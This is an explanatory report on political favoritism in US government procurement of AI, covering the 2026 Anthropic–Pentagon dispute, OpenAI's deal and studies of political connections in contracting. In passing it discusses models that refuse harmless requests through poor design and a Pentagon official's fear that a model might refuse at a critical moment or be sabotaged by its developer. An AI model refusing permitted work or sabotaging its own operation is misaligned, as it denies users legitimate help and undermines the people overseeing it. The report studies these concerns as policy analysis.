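# Political favoritism in government procurement and the safety practices of AI developers

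## How governments buy AI, and what counts as favoritism and as caution

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by governments. It can go wrong when officials choose a supplier for its political ties rather than its offer, and economists have long tried to measure how often that happens. The question arises again with artificial intelligence (AI) because few companies make the most capable models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all sell to the US government, but they differ in how close they are to the people who run it and in how careful they are about what their models can do. If officials favored well-connected developers and those developers were careless, public money would help them grow and discourage the others from being careful.

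Whether anything like this happens depends on how officials buy in practice and on what "favoritism" and "caution" mean. The US government, which the White House budget office calls the world's largest buyer (OMB, 2026), is a good case to study.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase begins when an agency states a need. In *Fostering trust through a risk-based approach to public procurement*, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, says corruption can enter at this stage, before any supplier has made an offer. Outsiders may influence officials, or the two sides may agree on the contract informally. Officials also make many choices at this point that no rule settles, such as whether the agency needs a chatbot for office work, which several firms could supply, or the particular product that staff already like.

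The agency then writes a specification, the list of things a product must do. An official who favors one company can require a feature or certificate that only that company has. The OECD lists such tailoring as a standard risk. It is hard to prove because a rigged requirement can look the same as a legitimately demanding one.

The next step is the invitation to bid. For a contract above $25,000, a US agency normally posts a solicitation on a public website, SAM.gov, that describes what it wants, how it will choose a supplier, and when bids are due (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources*, 2023). Officials have discretion over the exceptions, and those who want to avoid an open call can split one contract into several small ones or claim an urgency that does not exist.

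Agencies judge offers in one of two main ways. Under sealed bidding, they consider only price and price-related factors, so the contracting officer has little to decide. Negotiated contracting leaves far more to judgment and suits a product like AI better. The agency may take the cheapest offer that meets a minimum standard, or it may pay more for an offer that scores higher on factors such as technical expertise or past performance. It must tell bidders how much price matters relative to the other factors, but it chooses those factors itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal rules contain no complete list of non-price factors that agencies have to use. So unless another rule applies, the agency writing the solicitation decides whether a model's safety counts at all.

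Officials usually invite the best-rated bidders to discuss their offers before the final round. The Trump administration is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, and the new text no longer requires officials to hold talks with every shortlisted bidder, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026).

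When they sign a contract, the buyer and supplier agree on the price, length and terms, including what the buyer may do with the model, but contracts often change later. *Political Connections, Incentives and Innovation* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2015) examined 104,661 US government contracts worth at least $1 million each, awarded between 2000 and 2012. The parties later changed 75.9% of them, and the average contract was modified seven times. The mean award was $4.2 million at the start and $12.8 million over the life of the contract. Most of these changes are presumably innocent, but a supplier that won a contract fairly can still receive favorable changes afterwards, when no rival is bidding.

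When the contract expires, the agency renews it, reopens the competition or drops the supplier. The government can also exclude a firm from federal business by listing it on SAM.gov, which binds every agency. Governments seldom exclude companies that pay bribes. Of 427 foreign bribery cases that the OECD reviewed, 2 ended in exclusion. Officials can act much faster than this, however. On February 27, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office, took Anthropic off its list of approved suppliers on the president's order. It put the company back a month later, after a court injunction, according to GSA's announcement. Courts have since ruled both ways on the Pentagon's own ban. A California judge found it to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, and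 a federal appeals court backed it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### How AI reaches federal agencies

Open competition of the kind just described is the textbook route, but much of the government's early AI buying went another way.

The simplest alternative is the sole-source award, which an agency gives to one firm without competition after explaining in writing why no other firm will do. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave notice that it would make a sole-source award to Anthropic for its model, Claude, until it could run a competition. HHS defined its need as continuing its existing Claude deployment, which only Anthropic could do. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, objected that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the inconvenience of switching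 is not a normal justification, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

The HHS case also shows that the procurement route alone is not enough to infer favoritism. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon at the time, and earlier that year the president had ordered agencies to stop using its products. Habit is therefore a better explanation for this award than political closeness.

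Rules proposed in June 2026 may soon make sole-source awards easier. They would let contracting officers at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard approve such awards up to $10 million, compared with $900,000 at other agencies, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rules would also make publicly announcing awards above $5.5 million optional, though agencies would still have to follow separate rules on posting to the government's contracting website.

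The Pentagon can also use a looser instrument called an "other transaction", a binding agreement that falls outside many of the rules on advertising, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A defense office can skip the formal request for proposals, invite short papers or oral pitches, and then sign a prototype agreement. Production can follow without a new competition if the office used competitive procedures for the prototype, the firm completed it successfully, and the original agreement provided for production, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. Prototype agreements above $500 million and follow-on deals above $100 million need a written finding by Pentagon leaders that the work is essential to national security.

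The important choice therefore comes early, when the product is still a prototype. A losing firm also has fewer places to complain, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that hears many disputes over ordinary contracts, has decided it mostly lacks jurisdiction over these agreements, and the courts take only some of the cases. The route lets the Pentagon work quickly with companies that would not put up with ordinary defense contracting, and the law still calls for competition "to the maximum extent possible", so these features do not make it corrupt. But its use has grown fast, from 496 actions in fiscal 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal 2022, and the record is thin enough that GAO has urged the Pentagon to start systematically tracking the production contracts that come out of prototypes.

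Agencies have bought AI for everyday office use mainly through government-wide price deals. GSA has long kept a schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers from which agencies can order at listed prices. In 2025, it began negotiating directly with software makers under a program called OneGov, and AI developers offered nominal prices. GSA (2025) announced that August that an agency could have Claude for up to twelve months for $1. OpenAI offered the same price. A GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* said that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI deals, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

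A developer earns almost nothing from a one-dollar deal, but it gains users who get used to the product. Tillipman argues in the same article that the main drawbacks of such deals appear later, as the government becomes dependent and loses bargaining power. The HHS notice two months afterwards fits that prediction well.

Agencies no longer get all AI products nearly free. GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start in October 2026, at half the normal price per token (the unit of text developers charge for), and Anthropic followed with a 40% discount. Neither deal requires a minimum purchase. On the November 25, 2026 price list in GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), Google's Gemini still costs $0.47 per agency, xAI's Grok $0.42 and Perplexity's search assistant $0.25.

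Several developers can be on the list at once, so favoritism would show up in which ones get on it, how soon, and after what checks. xAI's deal came in September 2025, weeks later than planned, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. A safety team at GSA tried to reproduce the problem, and the agency then judged that Grok 4 met the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA wrote the standard, ran the test and judged the result, which left the outcome to its officials' discretion, though the test may have been a good one.

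### Connection and favoritism

A political connection is a tie between a firm and people in power, through donations, lobbying, former officials on the payroll, or personal closeness. Researchers tend to study the kinds that leave records. Brogaard and colleagues, for instance, look at companies' donations to candidates for Congress, which would miss a chief executive's personal closeness to the president.

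Favoritism means giving a supplier an award or better terms because of its connections or loyalty rather than what it offers. Outsiders can often look up a firm's connections, but they can't observe an official's reasons for choosing it. The useful test is whether the firm would still have won with the same offer but without the connection.

Connected firms can pass that test and still win more often than others, because connections sometimes come with expertise. A company that employs former officials may understand an agency's problems better and write a better bid. Brogaard and colleagues note that ties may bring firms undeserved contracts or may give officials information that helps them choose well. Connected firms could win more contracts in either case, so one has to look at the terms they get and how they perform to tell which explanation applies.

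A buyer can also legitimately use its discretion to act on a preference, provided that the preference concerns the product and the buyer would apply it to any bidder. A health agency, for example, might pick the same developer year after year because it cares more about privacy than speed.

Policy can also steer contracts toward some firms for reasons other than price and quality. Congress, for example, has set a goal that small businesses should receive 23% of the value of federal prime contracts. Few would call this favoritism, because the rule is public, any firm of the right size can benefit, and voters can remove the people who made it. An elected government may likewise decide that it wants AI adopted quickly, or that it wants no supplier to limit what the military does. Critics could consider such a policy reckless but not corrupt. It is harder to judge general policies that happen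 to fit one company, and orders that name one.

### Four meanings of "caution"

People call an AI developer cautious for several different reasons, and arguments about procurement often slide from one to another.

Safety practices are what a developer does to keep its models from causing harm: testing them, securing them against theft and misuse, building in safeguards, reporting incidents, and holding back unsafe releases. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected on safety grounds to the Pentagon's awards to four developers in July 2025. She argued that the deals had moved faster than proper testing usually allows, and that military systems have always needed an independent assessment to back up a supplier's claims.

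Usage restrictions are contract terms or policies in which a developer forbids certain uses of its model, such as surveilling citizens or firing weapons without human control. They are not evidence of whether the model works or whether a thief could copy it.

The refusal rate is how often a model declines a user's request. A high rate may reflect careful safeguards against dangerous requests, but it may also reflect poor design that makes the model refuse harmless medical questions. A developer that does the work well can lower the rate without making the model less safe.

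A company that publicly supports regulation is taking a political position. It may do so sincerely or because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, and in either case the position doesn't change its models.

A developer could let a defense ministry use its model for any lawful purpose and still keep the model under tight security, pay outsiders to test it, and delay a release that fails. That developer would be lax on usage restrictions but strict on safety practices. A competitor that bans all military work but guards its servers poorly would be the opposite. If a government punished the competitor for its ban, that would show that usage restrictions can lead a developer to lose business, but not that testing or security can.

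### How buying could change an industry's caution

Favoritism toward individual firms could lower the industry's average caution through selection or adaptation. Under selection, developers don't change their practices, but the average falls because the less cautious ones grow faster. Under adaptation, developers change their practices to win or keep government business.

A made-up example shows the difference between selection and adaptation. Suppose two developers of equal size score 8 and 4 out of 10 on safety practices, for an average of 6. Under selection, government contracts might make the second firm three times as large as the first, which lowers the size-weighted average to 5 although neither firm has changed its practices. Under adaptation, the firms stay equal in size, but the average also drops to 5 if the first cuts its practices from 8 to 6 to please the government. The remedies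 would differ, so one would want to know who wins the contracts in the first case and why the losers think they lost in the second. Either process can also raise the average if a government rewards caution.

Political favoritism in procurement can weaken safety practices among AI developers only if three conditions hold. First, some developers must win contracts that they would have lost without their political connections. Second, the favoritism must work against caution, either because connected developers are less cautious than the rest or because developers lose favor by being cautious, as when officials see their limits or warnings as disloyalty. Third, the contracts must be large enough to matter to companies that sell mostly to private customers, counting any other business they gain or lose along with a government contract.

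The argument depends on all of these conditions together, so weakness in any one of them weakens it. If connected developers win more often but are as careful as everyone else, favoritism wastes public money and leaves safety roughly where it was. If they are less careful but the contracts are tiny compared with their other income, selection will be too slow to notice. Adaptation might still be fast enough to notice, since a developer can change its behavior just because it fears losing a contract.

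## Three views of what government buying does to AI safety

Most people who have argued about this publicly were reacting to one dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a lawful-use term, a clause that lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's own policy prohibits it. Anthropic wanted to keep two usage restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded with a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a product endangers government systems. The designation bars the product from those systems and can bar contractors from using it in government work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

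Critics think the episode shows that officials punish caution. Pentagon leaders say they acted as any buyer would. A looser group of procurement scholars and policy institutes is more interested in what developers would do if the government made safety a condition of sale.

### Favoritism works against caution

According to the first view, officials reward loyal developers and punish those that refuse or criticize them, and other developers learn from watching this.

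Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has made both parts of this charge. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in her office's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026), she described "what appears to be retaliation" against contractors that want guardrails. Her main evidence is that the Pentagon used laws Congress wrote for genuine security threats, when it could have ended Anthropic's contract or kept using Claude only on unclassified systems.

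In a letter dated eight days earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that xAI had won Pentagon work too easily (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million although, in words she takes from NBC News, it lacked "the kind of reputation or track record" that usually leads to one. She asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its normal test and evaluation process. After newspapers reported that federal officials had warned about Grok, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that "political favoritism for Elon Musk cannot substitute for independent testing".

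Neither of them has shown that an official chose xAI because of Musk. Warren was still looking for proof in March, when she asked the Pentagon for its messages with him.

Anthropic, the company that lost business, says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its restrictions on Claude's use follow from what it knows about its product. It says it has not trained or tested Claude to run lethal weapons without human oversight, and it believes Claude cannot yet do so responsibly. If that is right, the weapons restriction is partly a safety practice, because a developer that finds its model unfit for a job ought to say so. The surveillance restriction is a weaker example because Anthropic's case for it is partly about civil liberties. Anthropic mentions the risk of errors, but it also objects that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could imagine AI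 doing this work.

As evidence of motive, the company cites an unnamed Pentagon source who told reporters that officials would "make sure they pay a price". It also points out that Hegseth threatened either to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act or to expel the company as a security risk, although a product can hardly be both indispensable and too dangerous to keep. In the complaint's introduction, reprinted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company says the harm extends to "others whose speech will be chilled".

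More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They wrote that the blacklisting "chills professional debate" on the risks of advanced AI, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so commercial interest is an unlikely motive for the brief. The employees aren't neutral, though. Nearly 900 people at the two companies had already signed a letter asking their own bosses to hold the same two lines as Anthropic.

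*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that expects to compete with such a rival has a reason to make some concessions before anyone asks. This adaptation can happen even if officials never punish anyone again.

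The evidence above is mostly about usage restrictions. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January is better evidence about safety practices. Hegseth writes in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. He calls for an end to "blockers" in a list that includes testing and certification, though the sentence could also mean that he wants faster testing rather than less of it. He also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

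Hegseth's most concrete demand is that developers make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which he calls a "primary procurement criterion". A developer could still hold back a model that fails its tests, because the 30 days begin only at public release. But a developer that spends three months checking a separate military version would score badly. The criterion applies to every bidder, regardless of political connections, so it supports the claim that government buying can work against caution but does not show whether political connections do.

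Anthropic's defenders include people well outside the Democratic Party. Dean Ball, who advised President Trump on AI, called the designation "attempted corporate murder", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute signed a brief for the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, a post from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, quotes the columnist Greg Ip's warning that a government win would let a president "cripple any company over political differences". That argument is about political punishment in general and would presumably apply to a company in any industry.

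### The government is a customer choosing what it needs

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, negotiated with Anthropic and has given the fullest defense of what followed. He argues that in a democracy, Congress passes laws, agencies write the detailed rules, and everyone else complies. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he calls it "not democratic" for a company to add limits of its own. He supports safeguards if developers tune them for military work, and said in the same conversation, "We want guardrails". The website Pirate Wires reports his view that the Pentagon and other agencies already have plenty of restrictions and safety tests.

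Michael also has a practical argument, which The Republic reported from a podcast. For three months he put scenarios to Anthropic. Anthropic offered an exception for one in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and another when he asked about a swarm of drones. Michael concluded that exceptions would never be enough, because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military will want AI for. This is a serious objection to any contract that lists permitted uses, but it is weaker against one that lists two forbidden uses, which is how Anthropic describes what it wanted.

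His third worry was dependence on one developer. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defense contractor, whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning because Claude was then the only such model cleared for classified work, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). He wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation, and whether a rogue developer might sabotage its own model. His solution was to bring in several developers on identical terms, and he said he was "not biased" and wanted "all of them".

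If Michael is describing his motives correctly, the Pentagon's choice was the opposite of favoritism. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the lawful-use term, Anthropic didn't, and the Pentagon bought from those who did. Anthropic replies in its complaint that its policy gives it no means to control or second-guess operations, and that the Pentagon had never reported a problem. Both sides could be right, because a developer may be unable to turn a model off and still have trained it in a way that makes it refuse at a bad moment.

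The best independent version of the buyer's case comes from Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who also thinks the Pentagon overreached. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, he writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He asks readers to imagine a president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He argues that anyone who thinks that president should be free to drop the company has to allow the current president the same freedom.

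But Rozenshtein's principle only justifies the Pentagon's buying from another developer. It doesn't justify secondary exclusion, which is the business a developer loses because the government's other suppliers must, or choose to, stop using its product. He thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI, partly because Anthropic's stand can't restrain a government that can buy from someone else.

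The Justice Department told the court that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and had nothing to do with the company's opinions on AI safety, The Jerusalem Post reports. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge who ruled against the ban in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". The appeals court that backed the Pentagon applied a different law. Hegseth made the department's position harder to defend when he announced the ban, because he attacked "the ideological whims of Big Tech" (quoted by Bloomberg Government).

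### OpenAI's claim that it gave up less than it seems

OpenAI accepted the lawful-use term. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the deal as a whole has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". OpenAI lists the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

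OpenAI means to enforce them differently. It runs the models only on cloud servers, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need them to run on devices in the field. It operates its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that screen requests and can block them), and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. The contract also names the existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI says these apply as they stand today, even if the government later changes them.

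Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that usage policies "are not a guarantee of anything" on their own (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). She added that Anthropic had relied on them because its classified models had fewer built-in safeguards. Anthropic's complaint partly supports her account, since it describes the company's government models as less prone to refuse, but it also says that those models go through rigorous safety testing.

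OpenAI's critics doubt that its contract binds anyone. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the extra language "window dressing". Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the Pentagon can change its own weapons policies at any time, though he thought the surveillance terms seemed to tie it to current readings of the law. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has published only part of the contract.

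Tillipman examines who interprets the contract terms. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws that the government interprets, and a company that disagrees with the government's interpretation usually gets a remedy only months or years later. She thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because it can stop a use while it is happening. In an academic paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that it could constrain the military more than Anthropic's restrictions would have. But nobody outside the deal knows what happens if it blocks a lawful use. In his strategy, Hegseth asks for models "free from usage policy constraints", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract language.

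The answer matters beyond OpenAI. Pressure on usage restrictions need not spread to safety practices if the Pentagon leaves the safety stack alone, but it will reach the safeguards if officials start treating blocked requests as a breach of the lawful-use term.

### Buying matters little, or could make AI safer

The third view combines two claims. The first is that government contracts are too small to change how developers behave. Few people openly argue this, but some evidence supports it. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million for each developer. On the day OpenAI announced its classified deal, it also announced that it had raised $110 billion from investors, more than 500 times that ceiling. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes federal AI buying as still experimental, but also finds that it is rising sharply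 and is concentrated in defense. When appeals judges declined to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, they described the financial harm to the company as "relatively contained".

Private customers can also push the other way. After OpenAI announced its deal, some users campaigned for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on domestic surveillance, a change Tillipman attributes to the backlash. The customers were reacting to usage restrictions, and few could have known much about either company's security or testing, but they made it commercially riskier to concede to the government.

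Counting only contracts leaves out secondary exclusion. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told a court hearing in March that at least 100 customers, including drug and finance companies, had asked to pause or cancel their business with the company. Anthropic plainly had more money at stake than its Pentagon agreement was worth, although a request to pause is not yet lost revenue and the lawyer had good reason to stress the damage.

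The other claim is that the government can use its buying power to make AI safer. Agencies already have a selfish reason to want this, since they bear the consequences when a model they use leaks data or makes things up. OpenAI's contract, for example, cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous systems. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, argues that the Pentagon should go further and buy only AI that meets clearly defined performance standards.

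Others would use procurement to influence a developer's conduct in general, not only the product the agency is buying. A 2026 White House executive order describes its program for evaluating advanced models before release as voluntary. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal procurement can make such a program compulsory in practice, because a company that wants the business has to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked the government to screen the most advanced models for security threats before release and to withhold contracts from developers whose models fail, according to the Miami Herald's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

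Cybersecurity offers a precedent. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 that Washington's cybersecurity framework had become a "de facto standard" for companies and governments worldwide because Washington is a major customer. AI lacks some of what made that kind of success possible. For many goods that governments buy, accredited laboratories check the product against a published standard. No comparable network of laboratories and certificates exists for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Cities need a new model for incentivizing responsible AI*.

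A badly written requirement can also backfire. In 2026, the GSA drafted an AI clause for its supplier catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned that the clause would probably reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices. Its paper *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* argued that the agency was trying to solve too many problems with one set of terms.

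That same draft exposes a tension in the third view, because a government that buys enough to raise the industry's standards also buys enough to lower them. The draft would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of the developer's own discretionary policies, which might include safety policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concedes in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) that procurement is a "time-honored and often appropriate" way to pursue public goals, but it objects that this clause would undermine trust and safety.

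### Where the views part

The three camps agree on more than their language suggests. Hardly anyone claims the Pentagon must buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Michael says he wants guardrails. They disagree on five questions of fact.

1. **Do political connections win awards?** Warren and Public Citizen suspect that they did for xAI, and Michael says he wanted every major developer on the same terms. Studies of thousands of ordinary contracts can show how often connections help, which gives a starting point for judging a single AI award but can't decide it.

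2. **Are connected suppliers worse, or more willing to take risks?** Complaints about Grok concern one product from one company. It could be careless for reasons that have nothing to do with its owner's friends.

3. **Do the AI awards show favoritism or an ordinary preference?** The useful comparison is with a friendly company that refused the same term, and so far there isn't one. OpenAI comes closest. It publicly opposed Anthropic's designation and kept its deal, which suggests that officials tolerate some criticism. But it had accepted the lawful-use term, so nobody knows how they would have treated it after a refusal.

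4. **How large is the pressure on developers?** Someone who counts contracts will find it small. Someone who adds lost private customers, and the fear of losing them, will find it much larger. The answer also depends on what officials object to, because a developer that could keep its customers by dropping a usage restriction has no need to cut back on testing.

5. **Can better procurement rules remove it?** Tillipman, who sees how much a buyer can demand, is also the sharpest critic of relying on it. She calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate", since a contract binds only those who sign it and the parties can rewrite it in private. Rules that require safety testing would help only if the officials who now prize speed could not waive them.

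## Do political connections win contracts?

Economists have studied this question closely, and political connections usually seem to help firms win government contracts or get better terms on them. In the best-known US estimates, the advantage is modest, about two percentage points for each extra friend in Congress, and is larger where officials have more discretion or face less scrutiny. None of these studies is about AI developers.

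### Why a simple comparison misleads

Officials occasionally leave direct proof of favoritism. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) recounts the case of Randy Cunningham, a California congressman who took campaign money and a 42-foot yacht from the defense contractor MZM in return for contracts. Prosecutors had a "bribe menu" he had handwritten on his congressional stationery. Such evidence is rare, so researchers mostly look for favoritism in statistics on who wins contracts.

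Comparing how often politically connected and unconnected firms win contracts is easy but misleading. In *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024) matched company records to 270,143 contracts awarded between 2009 and 2017 by 27 governments, mostly European, plus Australia and Canada. They counted a firm as connected if a former government employee was on its board or in its management. In a given year, 21.2% of connected firms received at least one contract, compared with 6.2% of the others.

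Connected firms were more than three times as likely to win contracts, but they also differed from other firms in every characteristic Cumming and colleagues could observe. A large company can afford to hire former officials and also makes more of the things governments buy, so it would win more contracts than a small one even without connections. When Cumming and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability, research spending and similar traits, the advantage shrank to 6.0%, which is far below the raw gap whether the figure means percent or percentage points.

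Statistical controls remove only measured differences. They don't show whether the connection or the contract came first, and a firm that expects a big order may start donating because of it. Firms also choose whom to support. Stephen Ferris of the University of North Texas and his coauthors found that companies move their donations toward more electable politicians when their own influence declines, according to the press release *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?* If firms tend to back likely winners, the winners' donors will differ from the losers' donors before anyone takes office.

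Cumming and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eichholtz and Floroiu in which each dollar of political donations was associated with $410 in additional US contract awards. This is too large to be a plausible causal effect. If the donations caused the awards, a contractor with a 5% profit margin would earn about $20 on every dollar it gave, and any company that donated less than the legal maximum would be passing up an extremely good investment. It is more likely that firms that already sell a lot to the government also tend to donate.

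### How the close-election design works

An ideal experiment would assign political connections at random, and nearly tied elections come fairly close to that. The close-election design compares firms that donated to candidates who barely won with firms that donated to candidates who barely lost. Both groups donated, so the comparison doesn't mix politically active firms with inactive ones. If nobody could have predicted the results, the two groups should be alike on average except that one now has a connection in Congress.

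In their 2015 draft, Brogaard and colleagues started with all House and Senate general elections from 2002 to 2010 that were won by less than five percent. For each firm and election year, they counted the winners of these races whom the firm had backed through its political action committee, the channel US companies use to donate to candidates, and subtracted the losers it had backed. A firm that backed three candidates in close races, two of whom won, scores 2 − 1 = 1.

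Next they measured how each firm's contracts changed between the four years before the election and the four years after it. Finally they estimated an equation of this form:

change in contracts = constant + β × (narrow winners − narrow losers) + controls

The controls are the firm's industry, the election year, and changes in the firm's size and market value. The coefficient of interest, β, is the effect of one additional net winner.

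The estimated effect (β) of gaining one more friend in Congress was a 1.7 percentage point rise in the probability that a firm's contract awards increased. A firm with a 50% chance of an increase would then have a 51.7% chance. The draft words this as "1.7% more likely", which could mislead. It also describes the outcome as receiving a contract, which is slightly different from an increase in awards, the outcome tested. The effect on the amount awarded was 6.7%, which is an ordinary percentage.

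Politicians on the committees for appropriations, budget or energy mattered much more than others. One additional net winner on those committees raised the probability of higher awards by 6.1 percentage points and the amount by roughly 21%. Those committees have the most say over spending, so this pattern supports the idea that the politicians caused the gains. The 1.7-point increase did not change when the test included only politicians from outside the state where the firm had its headquarters, so members of Congress looking after employers back home can't explain it. However, Ferris and his coauthors found that local politicians were more useful to firms than national ones, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

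The draft also covers contract terms. With each additional net winner, a firm was 1.8 points more likely to move toward contracts with fewer competing bids and 2.0 points more likely to see larger increases in its awards after signing. These effects are also small for a single politician, but a firm can back dozens of candidates.

#### How far to trust the estimates

The draft includes 104,661 contracts, but its main tests use only 1,192 to 1,398 observations, because each observation is one firm in one election.

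A more serious problem is that the average firm had a score of 1.26. If close races were decided by chance, firms would have backed about as many narrow losers as narrow winners, and the average would be near zero. Perhaps firms could predict the winners, or preferred incumbents, who may win more than half of their close races. Either would weaken the comparison with a lottery. In their 2016 version, Brogaard and colleagues reply that the surplus of winners came mainly from the 2002 election. The averages in 2004, 2006 and 2008 were between −0.03 and 0.23, and dropping 2002 left the results similar, which answers most of the objection.

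The 2016 version has a smaller sample of 82,771 contracts and looks two years ahead instead of four. Its estimates are close to the earlier ones, at 2.0 percentage points for an ordinary politician and 7.2 for one on a powerful committee. Firms' awards at signing rose by an average of $11.7 million per net winner. The paper also examines the economic stimulus of 2009, which firms presumably hadn't foreseen when they donated for the 2008 election. The effect on the chance of winning a stimulus contract was 3.8 points, nearly twice as large. The paper suggests that politicians had more room to steer this money because it came with very little oversight.

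The gap between firms that backed narrow winners and firms that backed narrow losers may partly reflect politicians punishing their opponents' backers as well as rewarding their own. Only 9.9% of contributions in the 2016 sample came from firms that backed more than one candidate in the same race, so a firm whose candidate narrowly lost is usually dealing with a politician it opposed. Economists tend to describe the gap as the value of a connection, but the data are consistent with either reward or punishment.

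#### What changed in the published article

The work was published in the *Review of Financial Studies* with a new title and a new test. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened to contracts around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. In one respect, a death is a better source of random variation than a close election, because a firm can hardly have planned for it.

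The main finding had also changed, and was now that connected firms bid low and then successfully renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their contracts. The article's abstract does not mention close elections or a higher chance of winning, or repeat any of the drafts' percentages, so the 1.7 points and the 6.7% are best treated as working-paper estimates. The versions are also in some tension, because the drafts found that connected firms received more money at signing, while the article finds that their advantage came later.

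*Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020), a Boston College notice about the article, explains a favored firm's low bid as a way to give the appearance of fairness. A simpler explanation is that a firm can afford to bid low if it is confident of getting more money after the award. In both cases the connected firm may win an honest comparison of prices, and an investigator who looked only at the award would find nothing wrong.

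### Boards, donations and the defense boom after 2001

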